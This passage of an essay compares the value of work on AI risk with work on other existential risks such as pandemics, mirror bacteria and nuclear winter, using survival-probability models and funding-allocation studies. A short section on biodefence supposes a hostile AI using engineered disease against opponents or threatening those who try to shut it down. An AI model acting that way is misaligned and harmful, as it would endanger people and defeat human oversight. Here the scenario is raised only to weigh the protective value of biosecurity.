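People who say that AI will solve the other risks often don't explain how. A superintelligence would probably be extremely good at inventing things, but an invention may also need factories, energy, test results and permission. Effective HIV drugs already exist, but patients still die when governments stop paying for them. If aligned AI obeys the law, it also can't use good solutions that the law blocks until somebody changes the law.

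Better telescopes and spacecraft, developed with AI's help, would clearly lower the risk from asteroids, because no one is trying to make an asteroid hit Earth. Natural pandemics are similar, since a virus can't use technology to overcome our defenses. But in a war or an arms race, opponents will have AI too, and better technology may leave neither side safer. By Toby Ord's estimates, natural risks make up only a tiny part of the total, so the remaining risk depends mostly on dangers that people create, which invention alone is least likely to solve.

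Superintelligence might still find new ways to persuade people, build trust between governments or enforce agreements. That possibility is a reason to expect the residual risk to be well below 100%, but not to assume it is zero.

People have overestimated before how completely a technology would change the world. In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nuclear weapons changed warfare enormously, but none of the three happened, and ordinary diplomacy and treaties continued to matter. If AI arrives in stages, work on other risks could remain useful well after the first very capable systems appear.

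### Residual risk in the running example

If *ρ* is residual risk, humanity's chance of surviving the hundred years is

0.997¹⁰ × 0.8 × (1 − 0.003*ρ*)⁹⁰

Only the last factor is new. It is the chance of surviving the ninety years after the transition.

| Residual risk | Gain from removing all background risk | Gain from removing it for the first ten years only | Gain from removing all AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
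| 0% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 19.4 points |
| 25% | 7.4 points | 2.2 points | 18.1 points |
| 50% | 12.2 points | 2.1 points | 17.0 points |
| 75% | 16.6 points | 1.9 points | 15.8 points |
| 100% | 20.8 points | 1.8 points | 14.8 points |

Removing all background risk raises the chance of survival more than removing all AI risk only if the residual background risk is above about 71% of its original annual rate. If *A* is the chance of surviving all the background risk, removing background risk raises the chance of survival by 0.8 × (1 − *A*), and removing AI risk raises it by 0.2 × *A*. These gains are equal when *A* is 80%. The chance of surviving the first ten years is 97.0%, so the chance of surviving the next ninety has to be 82.4%. That corresponds to a hazard of about 0.21% a year, or 71% of the original 0.3%.

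AI work can therefore come first even if aligned AI would fall far short of ending the other risks. In this example, reducing them by about 30% is enough. If AI also triples background risk before year 10, aligned AI would have to reduce the later hazard by about 49%.

The threshold assumes that people working today can remove both the earlier and the later hazard. Some work might last that long, such as a treaty that countries still obey in year 60 or buildings that filter germs out of the air. Other work will expire. A vaccine for today's viruses may do nothing against a disease designed in year 40 with tools that don't exist yet. If today's background work protects people only until the transition, it gains at most 2.4 points, and AI work comes first at every level of residual risk in the table. Even if a successful transition left the whole hazard in place, background work would have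 to remove all of the earlier hazard and about 71% of the later one to match removing AI risk.

To account for uncertainty about residual risk, suppose a successful transition either ends background risk or has no effect on it. Background work then comes first only if the chance that the transition ends the risk is below about 26%. The 24% from five independent premises at 75% each would be just low enough. But this calculation assumes that AI achieves nothing if any one of Bernard's premises is false. An AI that stopped every pandemic but failed to prevent wars would still remove a large part of the background risk.

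Residual risk could also exceed 100%. Bernard lists a future in which aligned AI helps people develop dangerous technologies faster than they can manage them. If a successful transition doubled the hazard, removing all background risk would gain 34.8 points, while removing AI risk would gain only 11.3. The same would apply if later misaligned AI, or criminals with obedient AI, added enough new danger to cancel out what the first AI removed.

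These possibilities also make it worthwhile to influence which kind of AI a successful transition produces. Suppose half of successful transitions produce protective AI, which ends background risk, and half produce obedient AI, which leaves it unchanged. Preventing failed transitions would then gain 17.1 points, and removing background risk would gain 11.6. Ensuring that every successful transition produced protective AI would gain 9.2 points, even if transitions failed just as often. People could work towards this by deciding in advance who may use powerful AI against other dangers and what limits they must respect.

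### If misaligned AI would make other work pointless

The pessimistic argument for working only on AI, that misaligned AI will kill everyone and so nothing achieved elsewhere will last, depends on failure being very likely. By the product formula, a 20% chance of a failed transition lowers the gain from removing all background risk from 26.0 points to 20.8, while a 90% chance would leave a tenth of the original gain.

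If aligned AI would end background risk, the gain from background work falls much further, from 20.8 to 2.4 points. In this example, that assumption reduces the value of background work by more than three times as much as the risk of misaligned AI does.

A nuclear war that killed everyone would also wipe out the benefits of other work, yet few people think everybody should work on preventing one. AI may deserve more attention because an AI catastrophe is more likely or easier to prevent, but those are ordinary reasons for ranking risks. Some AI failures might also leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship, and work on democracy or human rights could make such futures less likely or less cruel. Other work can also help the transition to advanced AI succeed. Countries that learn to share information about new diseases, for example, may find it easier to cooperate on AI.

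On both the hopeful and the pessimistic argument, AI undercuts other work, meaning that the work will achieve little or nothing. The argument for saving resources until after the transition is separate, because it concerns when to act. Other work can also be outweighed, meaning that it achieves a lot but AI work achieves more. At 50% residual risk, removing background risk still gains 12.2 points, but removing AI risk gains 17.0. Defenders of pandemic research could therefore refute the undercutting argument without showing that their work should take priority over AI work. To show that at these numbers, they would have to establish that removing background risk costs less than 72% as much as removing AI risk.

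AI can also make work on other risks more valuable. If most people can't make biological weapons today because they don't know how, controls on dangerous materials add only a little protection. Once AI can supply that knowledge, those controls may be the main thing still stopping them.

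## Estimating how much progress money and labour can buy on each risk

Removing all AI risk is worth more than removing all background risk in most versions of the running example. But a donor can only pay for a small reduction in one of these risks, and a reduction of a given size may cost far more for some risks than for others.

Suppose a successful transition ends background risk, so that removing all AI risk gains 19.4 points and removing all background risk gains 2.4. If $10 million could remove either 0.1% of the AI risk or 1% of the background risk, spending it on AI would gain about 0.019 points and spending it on background risk would gain 0.024, so background risk would be the better target even though it is smaller.

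These percentages are hard to estimate because nobody can observe success. A malaria charity can compare deaths in villages with and without its nets, but an AI safety organisation can't see what would have happened without its research. Even a century without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the research had helped. People therefore rely on expert judgments of particular plans and on general models of how hard unsolved problems tend to be.

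### Comparing work on AI with work on biology

In an October post in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025) put existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%. She nevertheless suggested that many generalists, such as people good at operations, writing or analysis, should probably move from AI to biosecurity.

That is right only if an extra person removes a much larger share of the biological risk than of the AI risk. If AI risk is 20% and biological risk is 3%, the share must be about 7 times as large. If they are 30% and 1%, it must be 30 times as large.

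Cotra thought work on biological risks might meet this threshold because far fewer people do it and more of it is straightforward. People can build systems that detect new pathogens, stockpile protective equipment or develop better ways to sterilise air and surfaces. In AI, especially outside technical research, she found it harder to tell whether a project matters or even does more good than harm. She said biology isn't her field and she relied partly on others to judge the size of the risk.

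Her main source was Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies that would cover the worst biological catastrophes. His team's plan combines protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures. The equipment and buildings are meant to keep society running until the medical countermeasures are ready. One reusable respirator he recommends filters out 99% of particles, lasts six months without a filter change and can be stored for 20 years.

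Snyder-Beattie argues that the high cost of biological defence relative to attack matters less than it seems, because a germ can't get through a wall or a good filter. He notes that a researcher made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, while the United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine. But he suggests that a philanthropist might protect all of Norway for about $50 million.

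According to 80,000 Hours, his team thinks the plan could at least halve the risk. Halving a risk of 1–3% would lower it by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. An AI programme with the same budget would match that by removing 2% to 7.5% of a 20–30% AI risk. Whether hundreds of millions of dollars can do that is uncertain, but it doesn't sound impossible.

The halving is also a forecast by the people who want to carry out the plan. They can measure how well a respirator filters air, but they can't test whether billions of people would wear one properly for months while others kept food, water and power supplies going.

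Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, raised two objections to Cotra's comparison. He first asked whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes that AI helps to cause, and whether it allowed for superintelligence arriving soon. Cotra guessed that it included people using AI to make more dangerous weapons but excluded a misaligned AI using disease to take over. She said it did allow for short timelines. If so, reducing the 1–3% on the grounds that aligned AI will soon end biological risk would count that effect twice.

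His other objection was that percentages of existential risk leave out much of what AI work can achieve. Such work might prevent a coup by whoever controls the AI, or make a surviving civilisation much better. Lifland also favours working on whatever will dominate the future once it exists. Cotra accepted this as a strong reason for people who care about those goals and suit the work. But she thought most generalists in AI were working on takeover or ordinary misuse, which are fairly comparable to biological risk. Her answer works for those generalists, but not for someone who could help decide who controls powerful AI.

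### How strong the evidence for biological risk is

The philosopher David Thorstad replied to Cotra that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology, and that he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what the threat was. In *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, he discusses leading effective altruists' estimates of 1–3.3% by 2100, and says many experts in biosecurity and public health doubt that the risk is high.

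Snyder-Beattie answered with a specific threat, mirror life. Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and immune systems have evolved to recognise those forms. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape most immune defences in people, animals and plants. It could persist in soil, living on nutrients that have no handedness, so people could catch it without meeting an infected person.

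This gives Thorstad the mechanism he asked for, but the evidence is indirect. Snyder-Beattie points out that people born with comparable gaps in their immune systems typically die in childhood. He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% and probably no more than 80%. Somebody would also have to build the bacterium. Some scientists think that would cost about $500 million, and nearly all scientists in the field now oppose building it.

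Snyder-Beattie once gave mirror bacteria a 1–2% chance of causing extinction, and thinks the scientists' opposition may have cut this to 0.25%. If he is right, persuading a small group of people removed around a percentage point of existential risk, which would be a very large reduction for the effort involved. But both figures are his own judgments, and no one can measure how much the risk fell.

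Other evidence supports Thorstad. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity*, Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience and concluded that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may not make them much easier to make in the near term. If the true biological risk is a tenth of Cotra's figure, biosecurity work has to be about 70 to 300 times as effective as AI work at removing a given share of the risk it targets to justify switching, and her case becomes very hard to defend.

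### Problems of unknown difficulty

Expert judgment about a plan helps little when nobody knows what a solution would look like. For such cases, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, in which spending on a problem achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold *D*, at which point the problem is completely solved.

Nobody knows *D*, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, between the least work *x* that could plausibly be enough and the most work *y* that the problem could need. The chance of success by the time people have done an amount of work *z* is then

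ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

Every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose people have done 1,000 person-years of work without success, and think the problem could take up to 100 times as much. Their chance of solving it in the next 1,000 person-years is ln 2 ÷ ln 100, or 15%. If it could take up to 10,000 times as much, the chance is 7.5%. Raising the upper limit a hundredfold only halves the estimate, which helps when the limit is a guess.

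The model needs adjusting when people know more than this. A project that includes a large routine task, such as manufacturing a billion masks, can't succeed before somebody pays for that task. A problem may also be impossible to solve. If there is a 40% chance that a solution exists, a project is worth 40% as much as it would be if a solution were known to exist.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, turned this into an estimate of value per dollar:

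*B* × *p* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

Here *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total work reaches *y*. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total work reaches 100 times the work done so far (*y*/*z* = 100). These guesses give $22 of benefit per dollar. The formula has the same three factors as the standard method for ranking problems: *B* is importance, 1/*R* is neglectedness, and *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*) is tractability.

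This formula measures the benefit of reaching a solution sooner, which suits fusion better than AI safety. Fusion power would still be useful if it came a year late, but a way of aligning AI would be useless if it came a year after a failed transition. When there is a deadline, what matters is the total work done by then. If that total will be ten times the work done so far, an extra person-year adds only a tenth as much to the chance of success as we would estimate from today's total. Early work can still be worth more than this if it attracts other researchers or shows them where to look.

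### Logarithmic returns across a whole field

AI safety and biosecurity each contain many problems. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that progress in a field like this will also tend to be logarithmic, so each doubling of resources brings about the same benefit. The argument has three assumptions:

- The problems range in difficulty over several factors of ten, with similar numbers at each level.
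- Harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable than easy ones.
- No single discovery is worth far more than all the others.

If people solve the easiest problems first, each new level of difficulty takes about ten times as much work as the last and yields roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt found similar results when people choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost, or work on everything at once. The pattern may not hold at the beginning or end of a field. In one of his examples, with 100 problems, doubling resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 divided the value of an extra unit by 1.4 rather than the expected 2, because people were running out of other problems to work on.

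Logarithmic returns are an assumption added to the standard formula. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, the formula gives the value of the next dollar no matter how progress depends on spending, but predicting the value of later dollars also requires an assumption about how returns diminish.

With that assumption, Cotra's argument holds even if biology is no more tractable than AI safety. Suppose that doubling either field would remove the same share of the risk it works on. If 100 people work on the worst biological risks, an extra person there does as much good as an extra person in AI safety once the AI safety field reaches somewhere between 700 and 3,000 people. The extra person in AI safety works on a bigger risk but enlarges the field by a smaller proportion.

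*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* applies the same assumption to careers. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The model starts with 350 people in AI safety and assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. One more career then averts 49 microdooms. If 3,500 people already worked in the field, it would avert about 5, so the estimate depends heavily on an up-to-date headcount. The post describes its models as "extremely naive and simple".

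### How much tractability can vary

Some effective altruists argue that most problems worth considering lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. They assume that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem would give a 10% chance of solving it. For a problem ten times less tractable, the chance would be 1%, so even ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, would give only about a 10% chance, and few solvable problems seem that hard. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and somebody has usually dealt with such problems already.

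The argument assumes logarithmic returns, a problem that people can solve, and some way for them to attack it. Teleportation would be enormously valuable, but physicists don't work on it because nobody knows where to start. The next doubling of funding can also achieve unusually little. Raising the budget for a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would barely help to protect billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might help protect them.

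Within these limits, if biosecurity work is a better use of resources than AI safety work, much of its advantage would have to come from neglectedness. If doubling AI safety work would remove 10% of AI risk, biosecurity can't be 30 times as tractable, because doubling it would then have to remove 300% of biological risk. Even if it were seven times as tractable, doubling it would have to remove 70%. The exception would be if nobody had a workable approach to AI alignment, since the tractability of AI safety could then be far below the usual range.

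### Resilient foods and AI safety

The most detailed published comparison of AI safety with work on another risk dates from 2022. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues) compared AI safety with preparing to feed people on resilient foods if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. These foods need little sunlight and include mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas.

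The researchers used a Monte Carlo model. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. They ran one version using a survey of risk researchers for some inputs, and another using the judgment of one co-author, Anders Sandberg. These were the main average inputs for food:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
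|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the preparation works | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |

For AI, they assumed that about 500 people would be working on safety when dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Each extra researcher would cost $6 million over a career and lead others to join. Their average inputs imply an existential risk from AI of about 5%.

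The first dollar spent on food was 400 times as cost-effective as spending on AI safety in the survey version and 100 times in Sandberg's. The hundred-millionth dollar was still about six times as cost-effective in the survey version and about four times in Sandberg's. At that point, food beat AI safety in 84% of the survey version's runs and 93% of Sandberg's.

Those percentages cover only uncertainty about the inputs, and the inputs are weak. Only eight of the 32 researchers invited to the survey replied, including two of the paper's authors. In 2023, the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three reviews of the paper (Reinstein 2023, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*). One reviewer described Sandberg's version as effectively a survey of one person, and considered it absurd that about $86 million could prevent so much of the harm from a nuclear war. The authors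 agreed that their cost figure was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

The reviewer also questioned the value of the first dollar, because if inventing a food costs $86 million, the first dollar achieves nothing by itself. The authors replied that early research is cheap and makes later success more likely. That is reasonable, but a factor of 400 still comes largely from assuming logarithmic returns in a field where people had spent under $1 million.

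Another reviewer asked about the assumption that food and AI are independent. The authors replied that they expected many interactions, such as a war destroying chip factories, but had left them out to keep the paper manageable. One interaction could change the result substantially. If aligned AI ends the danger from nuclear winter in year 10, preparation that would have worked for 20 years loses about half its value, and preparation that would have worked for 75 loses nearly nine-tenths. An AI risk of 25%, in the middle of Cotra's range, would also make AI safety almost five times as valuable as the paper assumed.

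This table makes both changes and leaves everything else alone. The figures show how many times as cost-effective food is:

| Spending on food | Survey version, published | Survey version, adjusted | Sandberg's version, published | Sandberg's version, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar | 400 | 40 | 100 | 3 |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Hundred-millionth dollar | 6 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.1 |

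The adjusted figures are rough. Extra funding for AI safety since 2022 has probably made another dollar there less valuable, while the higher cost of preparing resilient foods weakens the case for them. The figures still support the conclusion that some early work on resilient foods was probably an excellent investment, but the paper doesn't show that a large programme would be a better investment than AI safety today.

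A newer comparison puts AI safety and work on food much closer together in cost-effectiveness. *Introducing Impact List* presents a 2026 website that ranks philanthropists by the estimated effect of their donations. Under the site's default assumptions, AI existential risk is the most cost-effective cause. A commenter who has worked on resilient foods compared the site's figure of $137 per life saved through AI safety with an outside estimate of about $170 for policy work on food. That gap is far too small to show which is more cost-effective. The site relies heavily on AI models for its research, counts only the next 100 years by default, and doesn't distinguish the effect of the average dollar from that of the next one.

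### Whether alignment has a single solution

One argument for prioritizing AI safety is that alignment is a single technical problem, which one solution might resolve completely. Preventing nuclear war, by contrast, means managing many countries and crises indefinitely.

Having a single solution doesn't by itself make a problem more tractable, because tractability depends on how much of the risk each dollar removes on average. In Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, work that falls short of the solution achieves nothing. A project with a 1% chance of removing all AI risk is worth the same as one certain to remove 1% of it.

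A single solution would still have the advantage that people would only have to find it once and could copy it cheaply. But every important developer would then have to use it, even if it made their products slower or more expensive, and it would have to keep working as AI improved. Those tasks look more like the ongoing work of managing nuclear weapons than like a one-time discovery such as proving a theorem.

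Alignment also addresses only part of AI risk. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* argues that catastrophes in which people keep control of AI pose an existential risk comparable to that from losing control. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* likewise warns that a lot can go wrong while humans remain in charge. If half of the 20% risk in the running example came from people misusing AI that obeyed them, a perfect alignment technique would remove only 10 percentage points.

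Some biological risks may come closer to having a single solution. Mirror bacteria, for example, can kill people only if someone builds them, so a firm agreement among the few laboratories able to do so could remove most of the near-term danger. The agreement would still have to last, because AI and better tools may eventually let many more people build them.

### Work that helps against two risks

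Biodefence might also protect people from a hostile AI. An AI doesn't catch diseases, so it could use them to kill its opponents, or threaten to do so if anyone tried to shut it down. Snyder-Beattie argues that good defences would make such weapons less attractive to it. Cotra noted that her comparison leaves out this benefit and so somewhat favours work on AI risk, but she didn't think the effect was huge, because disease is only one way an AI could take over.

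The effect could still matter a lot to biosecurity, because AI risk is much larger than biological risk. Suppose AI risk is 25%, biological risk is 2%, and the two catastrophes never happen in the same future. Suppose also that a tenth of the AI risk, or 2.5 percentage points, comes from AI using engineered diseases.

1. A biodefence programme that halves the ordinary biological risk gains 1 point.
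2. If it also defeats half of the AI's biological attacks, it blocks attacks that account for another 1.25 points.
3. An AI that can't use disease may find another way to take over. If it would succeed in half of those cases, the programme gains only 0.6 points from them.
4. The total is about 1.6 points, so the benefit against AI makes the programme 60% more valuable.

To match AI safety, biosecurity has to remove 12.5 times as large a share of its risk as AI safety does, counting only ordinary biological risk. Including the extra benefit lowers this to about 8 times.

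The third step is the easiest to forget. Adding all 2.5 points to biodefence would be wrong, and crediting an AI safety programme with the same saved futures would count them twice.

Timing matters too. Respirators bought today that keep for 20 years would still be usable if the AI transition came in 10 years, so one stockpile could protect people from both dangers.

A funder should also subtract any harmful side effects. Denkenberger and colleagues considered whether a backup food supply would make nuclear war more likely or more destructive. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal, so leaders who expected their people to be fed might keep more weapons. The researchers reduced their estimate of the benefit of food preparation by an average of 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's. Both reductions rest on a rough calculation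 from how much arsenals shrank during the Cold War.

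## Dividing a fixed budget among risks

A funder who has estimated what money can achieve against each risk can put the whole budget where the next dollar does the most good or spread it over several risks. The better choice depends on how large the budget is and how quickly returns diminish.

### The ratio that decides the division

Elga and colleagues solved this problem for a simple case. A funder faces several independent risks, and humanity has to survive all of them, so the funder wants the product of the survival chances to be as large as possible. Two numbers describe each risk:

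- **Baseline survival chance, *s***: the chance of surviving the risk if the funder spends nothing on it.
- **Addressability, *a***: the gain in that chance from spending the whole budget on it.

Returns are linear, so half the budget buys half the gain, and the budget is too small to remove any risk completely.

What matters is the ratio *s*/*a*, which Elga and colleagues call complacency, *c*. It is low when humanity is unlikely to survive the risk or when money helps a lot, and the funder should start with the risk that has the lowest value. Spending on a risk then raises its complacency, because its survival chance improves. If we count money in whole budgets, each budget spent adds exactly one to *c*. This gives a simple procedure:

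1. Spend on the risk with the lowest complacency until it draws level with the next lowest.
2. Divide further money equally between those two risks until they draw level with another.
3. Continue until the money runs out.

As a formula, the amount that risk *i* receives is

*vᵢ* = *T*/*k* + (*c̄* − *cᵢ*)

where *T* is the budget, *k* is the number of risks that receive any money, and *c̄* is the average complacency of those risks.

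Suppose that, in the earlier example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%, the whole budget could raise either the 4% to 9% or the 40% to 80%. Spending it all on the first is the better of these two options, but the complacencies are close, at 0.8 and 1.0, so splitting the budget is better still. The formula allocates 60% to the deadlier catastrophe and 40% to the other, which raises overall survival to 3.9%, compared with 3.6% if the deadlier one gets everything.

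### Why a split is rare when returns are linear

In the version of the running example where a successful AI transition ends background risk, humanity has a 0.80 chance of surviving the transition and a 0.97 chance of surviving background risk in the ten years before it. Suppose the whole budget would add 0.020 to the first chance if spent on AI, or 0.024 to the second if spent on background risk. The complacencies are then 40.0 for AI and 40.4 for background risk. The first 42% of the budget goes to AI, which makes the two complacencies equal, and each risk then receives half of the rest. In total, AI receives 71% of the budget and background risk receives 29%.

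This division is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. With two risks, both receive money only if their complacencies differ by less than one budget. Everything should go to AI if the addressability of background risk is below about 0.0237, and to background risk if it is above about 0.0249, but nobody can estimate the effect of a biosecurity programme that precisely.

Getting the split exactly right adds very little to the chance of survival. The 71–29 split gives a survival chance of 79.544%, compared with 79.540% if all the money goes to AI and 79.520% if it all goes to background risk. All three are nearly two percentage points higher than the chance with no spending.

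A smaller budget makes a split even less likely. A donor with a tenth of the money would have addressabilities of 0.0020 and 0.0024, and complacencies of 400 and 404. The gap between the complacencies is about four of this donor's budgets, so the donor should give everything to AI, even though each dollar is as effective as before. With linear returns and realistic budgets, funders should therefore nearly always choose one risk.

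The assumption about aligned AI can determine which risk receives the money. If a successful transition left background risk unchanged, the chance of surviving a hundred years of that risk would be 0.74 rather than 0.97. Even with the same addressability, the complacency of background risk would fall to 30.8, and it would receive all the money.

### How diminishing returns make a split common

Elga and colleagues accept that linear returns are unrealistic. If returns diminish, each dollar spent on a risk makes the next dollar spent on it less useful, so other risks soon become better investments.

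If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of the total spending on a risk adds the same amount *d* to the chance *s* of surviving it. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to *d* ÷ (*s* × total spending). For the next dollar to be equally valuable on every risk, total spending on each should be proportional to *d*/*s*.

Suppose that, in the running example, doubling the spending on either risk would remove a tenth of that risk. Doubling would then add 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving AI and 0.3 points to the chance of surviving background risk. The best division gives about 89% of the budget to AI and 11% to background risk. If background work were somewhat more or less effective, these shares would change a little, but both risks would still receive funding.

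These are shares of what everybody spends, so a funder also has to know what others have already done. Imagine that other people have spent $180 million on AI and $10 million on background risk, and a new funder arrives with $20 million:

| Use of the new $20 million | Gain in the chance of survival |
|---|---|
| All on AI | 0.29 points |
| All on background risk | 0.38 points |
| $7 million on AI, $13 million on background risk | 0.40 points |

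Most of the new $20 million should go to background risk, even though AI is the much larger risk, because others have spent too little on background risk. If others had instead spent $50 million on each, all $20 million should go to AI.

### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people choose good divisions. In the first experiment, 783 Americans imagined that they ran an organisation for reducing existential risk. They divided $100 million among three disasters, aiming to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. For each disaster, they saw its probability and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. The researchers wrote 120 problems and gave each person six.

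People spread the money too evenly. Entropy, a measure of evenness, is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get the same. The best divisions had an average entropy of 0.83, and people's had 1.03. The gap may partly come from averaging across people. If one person gives everything to one risk and another gives everything to a different one, their average looks like an even split.

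People's other mistake was giving too little weight to survival chances. The researchers fitted a simple rule to people's answers and to the best answers, then compared the weights. People gave addressability about 80% of the weight it had in the best answers, but gave baseline survival only about 27% of its weight there. They understood that money should go where it achieves more, but mostly missed that each point of survival gained is worth more when the chance of surviving that risk is low.

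A second experiment tried to fix this by changing the wording. One group of 797 people saw how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, rather than how much it would lower the chance of the disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding it, so they didn't have to calculate the important ratio themselves. The two new groups brought the study's total to 2,072 participants.

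Neither wording helped. People's answers were much like those in the first experiment, and the correlation between their divisions and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both groups. The multiplying numbers also seem to have confused people, because 59% of those who saw them failed a question checking that they were following the task, compared with about 34% in the other groups. One of the statistical tests couldn't have found an effect of wording, because it compared average shares, and three shares that add up to 100% always average a third. But the correlations still show that the new wordings didn't bring people closer to the best divisions.

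An overly even split does little harm when the options are nearly tied. In the running example, dividing the money equally lowers the chance of survival by only about 0.002 points. If background work were half as effective, the same split would lower it by about 0.5 points, a quarter of what the budget could achieve. The habit of splitting evenly may also come from ordinary life, where returns usually diminish and spreading money is often sensible, although the instructions made clear that returns were linear here.

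Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total existential risk, rather than asking them to compare projects one by one. They didn't test this, and their participants were members of the public rather than policymakers. It is still good advice, because someone else does the multiplication and the decision-maker only has to pick the budget with the largest estimated reduction. The labels would be only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them.

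### When society shouldn't avert every catastrophe it can afford to

Elga's funder has a fixed amount to spend. A government can raise more money through taxes, so it also has to decide how much to spend altogether. Martin and Pindyck show that when the projects are large, it can be a mistake to avert every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost.

They measure both sides as a share of everything society consumes, now and in the future. The benefit *w* is the most that society would give up to avert a catastrophe, and the cost *τ* is the permanent tax needed to pay for it. They then convert both into wellbeing:

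- *B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−*η*) − 1
- *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1−*η*) − 1

Here *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and the formulas assume that it is above 1. If *η* is 2, then *B* is *w*/(1 − *w*) and *K* is *τ*/(1 − *τ*). Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score:

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Martin and Pindyck summarise this rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". The score is a fraction that equals 1 if no risks are averted. Each extra project adds its benefit to the numerator but multiplies the whole denominator by a factor that depends on its cost, so it needs a larger benefit relative to its cost than it would if it were the only project.

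In one of their cases, *η* is 3 and society faces a large catastrophe and a smaller one. Averting the large one costs 20% of consumption, and society would give up 60% to do it. Averting the smaller one costs 10%, and society would give up 20%. Each project is worth its cost when considered alone. But once society averts the large catastrophe, averting the smaller one is worth only 4.3% of consumption and still costs 10%, so society should not avert it.

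As in the earlier example of two disasters, removing one threat lowers the benefit of removing another, because people expect to be richer once the first is gone. The American Economic Association gives the example of a society that removes the threat of catastrophic climate change and should then be willing to pay somewhat less for protection against asteroids.

Society can't find the best set by choosing the best project, then the next best, and so on. Martin and Pindyck give an example with *η* at 2. Averting a major catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting either of two minor ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. These are the scores:

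| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One minor | 1.28 |
| The major one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The major one and one minor | 1.39 |
| Both minor ones | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one catastrophe should choose the major one, yet the best set of catastrophes to avert does not include it. In general, finding the best set requires comparing every possible set, and seven catastrophes give 128 sets.

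Small catastrophes cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many identical ones, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. If *η* is 2, society should avert only 17 of them, even if there are hundreds.

### An application to seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real threats. Some of their inputs, such as the frequency of floods, are based on a fair amount of data, but others, such as the chance of nuclear terrorism, are subjective guesses. The researchers call the numbers speculative and largely illustrative.

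| Catastrophe | Cost | Benefit if *η* = 2 | Avert? | Benefit if *η* = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

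Every project is worth doing when judged alone in both versions, but society should carry out only five of the seven when *η* is 2 and four when it is 4. Climate catastrophe is included only when *η* is 4, because a high *η* gives severe losses more weight. The model treats climate catastrophe as rare but severe, with a 0.4% chance a year and an average loss of 20% of consumption. A funder who used this method for real decisions would have to defend their choice of *η* as well as their risk estimates.

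Partial measures don't remove the problem. If reducing a threat in two steps always costs the same as making the whole reduction at once, society should usually avert each catastrophe completely or not at all, with at most one exception. If the first steps against every threat are nearly free and the last ones are prohibitively expensive, society should do something about all of them. Rising costs lead it to spread its spending, as they do for Elga's funder.

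### How far this applies to extinction

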